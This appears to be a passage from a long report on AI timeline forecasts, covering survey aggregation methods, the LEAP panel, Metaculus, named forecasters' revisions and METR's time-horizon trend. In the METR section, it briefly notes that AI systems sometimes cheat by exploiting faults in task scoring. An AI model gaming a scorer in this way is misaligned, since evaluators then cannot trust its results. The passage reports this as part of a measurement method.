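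AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a summary of the previous round of the survey, acknowledges that its headline forecast for HLMI "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL. People who quote the HLMI forecast rarely include this warning. Readers who have seen only "2047" can't know that several hundred researchers, chosen at random from the same pool, gave answers that work out to 2116.

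### From three numbers to a curve

Analysts make further choices after collecting the answers. Each respondent provided three pairs of numbers, but some people gave probabilities for ten, twenty and forty years, others for ten, twenty and fifty, and others gave years instead of probabilities. To combine these answers, analysts first have to turn each person's three points into a complete curve.

Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a family of smooth curves whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points, but usually not three, so the computer looks for the curve with the smallest total error. Adamczewski found that this curve often matched two points and missed the third badly.

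One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The software accepted the fit because it measured error as the simple difference between the probabilities, which was only about ten percentage points. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

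Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the group's dates barely moved. A gamma curve can seriously misrepresent an individual respondent, but most of the original fits were acceptable and the bad ones had little effect on the combined forecast.

Fitted curves are less reliable beyond the years that respondents considered. People who named probabilities for FAOL had to consider only the next fifty years, and their median answer for the fiftieth year was 10%. More than half of them therefore gave no probability as high as 50%. Their 50% dates come entirely from the shape of the curve that an analyst chose, and those dates are part of the calculation behind 2116.

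### Three respondents, three group dates

Once each person has a curve, analysts have to combine the curves, and here the choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose that three researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have 50% dates of 2030, 2045 and 2200, and that their curves include these points:

| Year | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 23% | 20% |
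| 2045 | 70% | 50% | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| 2065 | 80% | 65% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| 2100 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 2200 | 98% | 92% | 50% | 80% | 92% |

Taking the median probability for each year gives a group date of 2045. Averaging the probabilities instead, as Grace and colleagues do, gives 2065, and averaging the three 50% dates gives 2092. The underlying forecasts are the same in each case, and an analyst could truthfully report any of these dates as the year in which "researchers" expect an even chance.

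Averaging the dates is the worst of these methods, because one extreme answer can outweigh all the others. If Chloe's 50% date were 3000 instead of 2200, with her earlier probabilities unchanged, the average date would move from 2092 to 2358, while the other two methods would give the same dates as before. The real survey includes answers much more extreme than Chloe's. The median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the mean was 457,000 years.

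The choice between the average and the median probability is harder. The median limits the effect of extreme answers, but it also discards information. If Chloe, one of the three forecasters, raised her probability for 2045 from 3% to 49%, the median for that year would still be 50%, while the average would rise from 41% to 56%.

The average also has the weakness that it hardly changes when a forecaster calls an event extremely unlikely instead of unlikely. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%. If the second forecaster answers 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to combine odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For two forecasters, they multiply the odds together and take the square root. The group's probability then falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, which reflects the second forecaster's change of mind much better.

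Adamczewski could not use that method on the survey, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined result zero. As an experiment, he limited how extreme any forecast could be before combining the odds. The results came closest to the ordinary average when he treated every forecast below about 10% as 10% and every forecast above about 90% as 90%. Those limits are strange, because the survey had explicitly asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

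In the real data, as in the invented table, the median probability starts below the average and later overtakes it. This happens because most people give low probabilities for the early years, when a few enthusiasts pull the average up, and high probabilities for later years, when a few sceptics pull it down. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the group look more certain about the timing.

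The pattern is most extreme for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. A single 50% date therefore doesn't describe a typical view and depends mainly on the relative size of the two groups.

### Pooling the two milestones

Adamczewski also proposes a remedy for the selective quoting of 2047. Since HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, he pools the answers to both questions and gives each question equal weight. He then takes the median probability for each year. The dates differ greatly from those that Grace and colleagues' method produces for each milestone alone:

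| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The second row comes from Adamczewski's own run of the calculation, which is why its middle date is 2110 and not the published 2116.)

The pooled date for a 50% chance is 26 years later than the well-known date for HLMI alone, and the date for a 20% chance is 17 years later. But the pooled date for an 80% chance is slightly earlier, even though pooling added hundreds of much later forecasts. This is because the pooled dates use the median instead of the average, and the median doesn't depend on how far away the most sceptical people put the milestone.

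Pooling makes it harder for writers to pick whichever date suits them, but it also treats the two wordings as equally trustworthy, which nobody has shown. If the questions about particular jobs pushed the FAOL dates too late, the combined result includes that error. If the phrase "every task" led people to overlook the hardest work, pooling corrects only half of the resulting error.

Adamczewski says he has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is. He chose the median because it gives the same result whether an analyst combines probabilities or years. His date of 2073 is therefore best read as showing how far a reasonable analyst can move the headline date without collecting new answers.

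He also points out that the usual practice is inconsistent. Grace and colleagues report HLMI and FAOL separately but merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. An analyst who objects to combining different wordings should object to merging either pair, and would have to replace "2047" with "2040 or 2057, depending on how you ask".

Adamczewski is most confident about a change that doesn't alter the forecast dates: showing how widely the respondents disagree. After pooling, the middle half of respondents gave full automation chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

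### How settled the researchers' beliefs are

Some of that spread may come from differences between versions of the survey rather than disagreement between people. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", because the same researchers would have answered differently if they had received another version. Most respondents probably had no date in mind when they opened the survey and worked one out from the question in front of them, whether it gave a row of years or a list of jobs.

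The choice of format alone moved the HLMI date by 17 years, so a difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different questions could easily come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing effects within a single definition are ten to fifteen years, slightly less than Grace and colleagues found. Sarma and colleagues attribute the much larger gap between HLMI and FAOL to the definitions, but the two definitions are so similar that much of the gap is probably a framing effect too.

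Comparisons between rounds of the same survey are much more reliable. Grace and colleagues used the same formats in 2022 and 2023, so any bias from the wording should be about the same in both years. In 2023, the format that produced the later forecast gave a result of 34 years, which was still shorter than the combined result of 37 years in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, though it is unclear exactly when they expect it.

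Some answers change little with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked in three different ways how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was always 5% or 10%. Respondents seem to have a more stable view of whether the danger is serious than of when full automation will arrive.

A framing effect shows that at least one of two answers is wrong, but not which one. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another team's research, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. As AI Impacts argues, the lower estimates would still need independent support, because a list of tiny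 risks can pull an answer down just as a list of distant years can push a date back.

Grace and colleagues also used both formats for their 39 shorter-term tasks, so anyone can check which format came closer as machines master them. This should eventually provide some independent evidence about which format to use for timelines. But if AI progresses faster than most researchers expected, the fixed-probabilities answers will score better simply because they are earlier, even if that format is no better for finding out what people believe.

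## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and named forecasters

A survey respondent typically gives a date once, after a few minutes' thought. Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly and score their answers when they can. A few individuals have published dates often enough that readers can see how their views changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About 340 experts joined: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three waves of questions.

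The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In the next wave, which it describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked instead about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy.

### LEAP's definition and dates

For Wave 8, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute fixed the professionals' performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals get better at their jobs by using AI.

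The definition is demanding because it covers every office job. A system that beats nine out of ten professionals in all of them except air traffic control is not yet AGI. However, the 90th percentile is below the level of the best specialists, and a system may fail at a tenth of each job. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, in which AI must exceed *top* human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The panel's dates apply to the first definition, not to the one in the footnote.

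The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave about an 80% chance, but expect it slightly earlier, in 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute had no earlier AGI dates from the panel for comparison, but it did repeat a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's scale, level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest given how much AI improved in the nine months between the two surveys. Before Wave 8 closed, a new model had nearly reached the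 score on software tasks that the median expert expected only by the end of the year.

### Converting 2050 into an ordinary 50% date

The 2050 date applies only if AGI comes before 2100. To include the one-in-five chance that it doesn't, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
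| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Experts gave a conditional chance of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in the middle of 2057. If the superforecasters' answers are spread out in a similar way, their overall chance reaches 50% around 2054 or 2055.

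This is only approximate, partly because the real curve need not be straight, but mainly because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate lists of answers. The expert in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the other. Imagine a panel of three people:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Date, if it comes | Own overall 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 2075 | about 2077 |
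| Second | 80% | 2040 | about 2047 |
| Third | 40% | 2050 | none before 2100 |

The group's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as in LEAP, and the conversion gives 2057. But the median of the three people's own 50% dates is about 2077.

Real panellists are probably more consistent than this. People who are nearly sure that AGI will come tend to expect it soon. If the two lists were in the same order, the same person would be in the middle of both, and the conversion would work well. The institute could settle this by calculating each panellist's figure and taking the median.

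### AGI as a majority vote

LEAP's question is whether most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it will exist. No outside authority certifies AGI, so the institute has the panel decide when a forecast has come true.

The panel's vote could come late, because somebody has to compare the system with professionals in every kind of office work, and a cautious panellist may wait for the results. It could also come early, if an impressive demonstration persuades panellists before anyone has checked the less glamorous occupations. A delay of a year or two matters little to a forecast of 2057, but a great deal to someone who expects AGI in 2028. The institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so anyone who forecasts a vote in 2050 has to imagine the panel that will hold it.

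A similar question caused a dispute in 2025. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as best matching reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

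A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win, so the expected share of votes is different from the probability of winning. The mistake is more complicated than confusing these two numbers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed this by separating three questions: whether progress will be rapid, whether "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it.

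Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

Suppose the same expert expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The best answer to the question about shares depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the expert should give the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is 35%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the expert should give the likelier outcome, 20%. LEAP squares the errors, but probably few people worked this out at the end of a question more than three pages long. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

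Murphy and colleagues corrected their wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. They defended the question, arguing that researchers can score it in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask it, but titotal rightly says that it can't replace asking experts what they believe, and suggests asking both. The correction affects one question out of eighteen, but it is the one that readers interested in timelines were most likely to quote.

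Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also complained that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and may have started to think of it as the minimum. That scenario includes household robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors replied that people only had to pick the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

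The AGI question in Wave 8 is better than the scenario question because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote. Answers still depend on beliefs about the panel as well as beliefs about AI, but the distortion is small at high probabilities. An expert who answers 80%, and who trusts the panel as much as the expert described above, must think that AGI itself has an 86% chance.

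The institute's summaries are still worth checking against its full reports. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how superforecasters are portrayed.

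### Metaculus and its checklist

Metaculus, the forecasting website, uses a list of tests instead of a vote. Barnett (2020) put the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* to its users in August 2020, and they have been updating their answers since.

A single, unified AI system has to meet every condition. The first is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces this condition word for word. According to Longterm Wiki, the other conditions are robotic abilities and high scores on two sets of questions, MMLU for academic subjects and APPS for programming.

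A checklist is useful because people who disagree about the meaning of intelligence can still agree on whether a system has passed. But this one is too strict in some ways, since a system that did every office job in the world would fail if it couldn't control a robot. It is too lenient in others, because none of the four tests requires weeks of independent work, and a system that passed them all might still be unable to hold down a job. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a company with a very capable system may see little point in a two-hour imitation game, especially if it has trained its chatbot to tell people that it is a machine.

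The median date has moved a long way, and not always in the same direction:

| When Metaculus users forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about fifty years away |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| September 2026 | February 2033 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 |

In February 2025, Metaculus also put the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. The date for February 2026 comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the one for September comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters.

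The latest Metaculus median for the arrival of AGI is April 15, 2030, within two weeks of the median in February 2025. The forecast date was a little over five years away then and is less than three and a half years away now. The median has moved almost three years earlier since September.

It is hard to tell how many people changed their minds, because the number who have made forecasts also grew, from about 1,500 by February 2025 to about 1,900 now. Forecasts on an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, also moved to later dates during 2025. In December 2024 the median was December 11, 2026, but by October 2025 it was in the second half of 2027.

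The Metaculus date is about 27 years earlier than the one calculated from LEAP. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, since Metaculus doesn't require a system to outperform professionals in every office job, or to do so at a reasonable price. But LEAP doesn't require robots, which should make its date earlier. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, when the Metaculus median was still around 2033, but even then the two dates were more than twenty years apart.

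### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both had been naming dates for much longer. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects them, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds another round. These are some of their 50% dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

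| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The older entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 date is a guess based on a 30% chance he once gave for 2040, and some of his other dates were for slightly different milestones.

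Newspapers covered the changes of 2025 as a retreat, and some exaggerated it by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the 50% date in the new one. *AI 2027* is set in the single year its authors considered most likely, but Kokotajlo's 50% date was already 2028 when it came out. The two dates can be far apart when a forecaster is very uncertain, as both men were. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2195.

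In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought progress had been somewhat slower than in their AI 2027 scenario. In early 2026, programming agents improved faster than they expected, and they moved their forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. By August, a reader of their charts put Kokotajlo's date at November 2028.

The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI itself. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance before 2029.

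A superhuman AI researcher isn't AGI, but the group expects it to lead to AGI fairly quickly. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project adopted that assumption for all its forecasts in August, after realising that its members had been treating the possibility of a slowdown differently. Someone who thinks governments may well step in would therefore expect later dates. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt that any would change the overall conclusion.

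Other forecasters have revised their dates in the same direction as them at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecasts of fifteen people and groups who had each published at least two dates, including Hassabis, Todd, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Metaculus crowd. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and only Todd moved to an earlier date that year. Everyone who published a new date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

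The comparison is loose because the forecasters used different definitions and FutureSearch had to estimate some of their ranges. But it shows the same people changing their minds, whereas a crowd's median can shift just because different people take part.

Fifteen forecasters moving together are still much weaker evidence than fifteen independent judgements, because they watch the same measurements, especially METR's, and read one another. Kokotajlo chose a slower figure for one of his estimates in August partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who is also on the chart. FutureSearch also points out that forecasters who can tell which way they will next revise their forecasts should revise them now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that they were too slow to react.

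In mid-November, Mowshowitz (2026) listed several more revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Ege Erdil, one of the forecasters on FutureSearch's chart, still gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

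### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety and related fields answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Half of the group chose a date between about 2032 and 2037 as the point by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. For a 25% chance, half chose a date between about 2028 and 2032.

The 59 respondents agree much more closely than the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The middle half of those researchers' 50% dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The later survey followed two more years of progress, but that can hardly explain why a range of more than 75 years shrank to five. The 59 more likely agree because they belong to a small community whose members go to the same meetings and read the same forecasts.

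The range shows how far apart the forecasters' 50% dates are, not how sure each forecaster is. The group's typical 25% and 50% dates are about four or five years apart, which suggests that most of them expect AGI fairly soon.

### What companies expect

The heads of AI companies give earlier dates than almost any panel. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. 80,000 Hours summarised the leaders' position at that time as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and listed the lack of a clear definition as a weakness.

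Hassabis, once a cautious forecaster, has shortened his estimate for AGI. In August 2025 he thought it might be five to ten years away, earlier in 2026 he said three to five, and he now says two to three, which would mean late 2028 or 2029. He still uses a demanding definition, a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, so the shorter estimate doesn't seem to come from a weaker definition. Hunt, who reported the change, couldn't say what technical progress had prompted it.

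Anthropic made its prediction official in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to check, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood works on AI safety, and its researchers take the prospect of powerful AI seriously. The post still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

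Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared the company's staff with American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Such a discovery would not amount to AGI, since a system could make one and still be very bad at other work, such as bookkeeping.

Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do when Anthropic polled them in August. This suggests that the public expects less mainly because it thinks AI will improve more slowly, not because it hasn't noticed how good AI has become. The reasons to trust company leaders about the pace of improvement, and the reasons to doubt them, also apply to Anthropic's staff, and the survey can't show which matter more.

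### Who joins, and what they stand to gain

LEAP provides a partial check on whether forecasts differ by profession. Across the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and people from industry. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people in industry are excited about it. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel provides little evidence about views within the companies with the most at stake.

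Forecasts seem to depend more on how people join a group than on their occupation. In the first half of 2026, LEAP's experts, whom the institute recruited for their standing in their fields, gave a 50% date of about 2057. Metaculus users, who volunteer, gave 2033, and half of the safety leaders gave dates between 2032 and 2037. The volunteers and safety leaders may have understood something that LEAP's experts missed, but selection could also explain the gap.

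Each group also has something to gain from its answer. A safety organisation can raise money more easily if the danger seems near, and a company can raise far more if its product seems near. A professor on the LEAP panel has the opposite incentive, because one who wrongly predicts AGI by 2029 will look foolish, while one who predicts 2060 will have retired by the time the forecast can be checked. Scoring is supposed to counter both incentives, but it works only if the outcome is known in time, and Metaculus's AGI question is scheduled to close on December 24, 2199.

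Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for selection bias. In 2021 his 50% date was 2060, partly because he discounted the views of people drawn to AI and AI safety, who he assumed were biased towards early dates. The following year, language models did much better on two tests than he and other forecasters had predicted, and he moved his date to 2050. Discounting those views was reasonable, but it had led him to give too little weight to people who were right about how fast the models would improve.

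## Measured performance and what its trend implies

Many forecasters now base their dates partly on METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters.

METR asks how long a job an AI can be trusted with, which is closer to a manager's question about a new employee than to Turing's question about imitating a person. Forecasters can plot the length of the job against the date and extend the line, which they can't do with a yes or no about whether a machine thinks.

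### Timing people, then machines

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a computer can check the result.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the square root of 1 × 4.

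METR then has an AI system attempt each task six times and looks for runs in which the system cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

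A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

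METR's task lengths also reflect how long a newcomer to the project takes. The people it times have never seen the project before, and someone who knew the code well would often finish sooner. A 27-hour task may therefore take an experienced employee much less than 27 hours.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks, puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and the original GPT-4, from 2023, at under four minutes.

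By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, counted only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in the set, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

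Longer tests are expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and was using estimates for the others.

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

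Going from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. This rough estimate is close to METR's figure, and the small difference is not surprising because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

### Extending the line

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. To find how many doublings separate 27 hours from either target, divide the target by 27 and take the logarithm to base 2. A working month is 2.6 doublings away and a working year 6.2. The table also shows how long it would take to reach higher success rates, both at the current pace and at the seven-month doubling that METR first reported in 2025:

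| Length of task | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 50% | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working month | 80% | 4.6 | 17 months | 32 months |
| Working month | 99% | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |
| Working year | 50% | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Working year | 80% | 8.2 | 30 months | 57 months |
| Working year | 99% | 12.8 | 46 months | 90 months |

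The rows for 80% and 99% use an assumed β of 1, a round number chosen for illustration. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. On that assumption, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes.

Whether a manager can trust the system with a 27-hour job therefore depends on what happens when it fails. A programmer whose tests reliably catch bad code can discard a failed attempt and run the system again. A lawyer who would have to redo the whole job to find the mistake gains very little from a system that succeeds half the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends look alike. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

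The dates in the table, counted from November 2026, run from August 2027 to the first half of 2034, so none is decades away. The most demanding row would take twenty years only if horizons doubled about every 19 months on average, more than five times slower than they do now.

But no row in the table is a forecast of AGI as it is commonly defined. The trend describes software tasks with checkable answers, and anyone who extends it to AGI assumes that other kinds of work will follow the same trend.

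### How long a horizon is long enough?

Cotra doubts that a working year is the right standard for AGI, though it seems a natural one because many people's jobs include projects that last that long. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour and can't usefully be shared out, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. But a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, and would probably finish sooner if it did. Projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller ones.

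If long projects are just made up of shorter ones, AI may never need a year-long horizon. Systems that could reliably do two weeks' work might complete a project of any size, with some managing the work and assigning pieces to the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might itself take two months. Still, AI agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more notes and plans than a human team would.

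Sarma and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for governments, which they say should revise any plan that assumes a long wait for AGI once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Two weeks' work is 80 hours, about 1.6 doublings from a 27-hour horizon, so at the current pace AI would reach it in under six months. By March 2026, agents had completed some unusually well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that Cotra thought would take a person weeks or months.

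### Will the doubling continue?

The doubling time depends on which years are included. In January 2026, METR found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress had sped up, but the estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%.

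Errors in the horizons matter less to a forecast than errors in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months.

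ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they really are, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow.

A doubling may also represent more progress at one point on the scale than at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range. It doesn't explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task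 length outside that range.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. While this practice used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

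Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR's time horizon measures performance on the same kind of task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated similarly.

### From brain-sized computing to the AI Futures model

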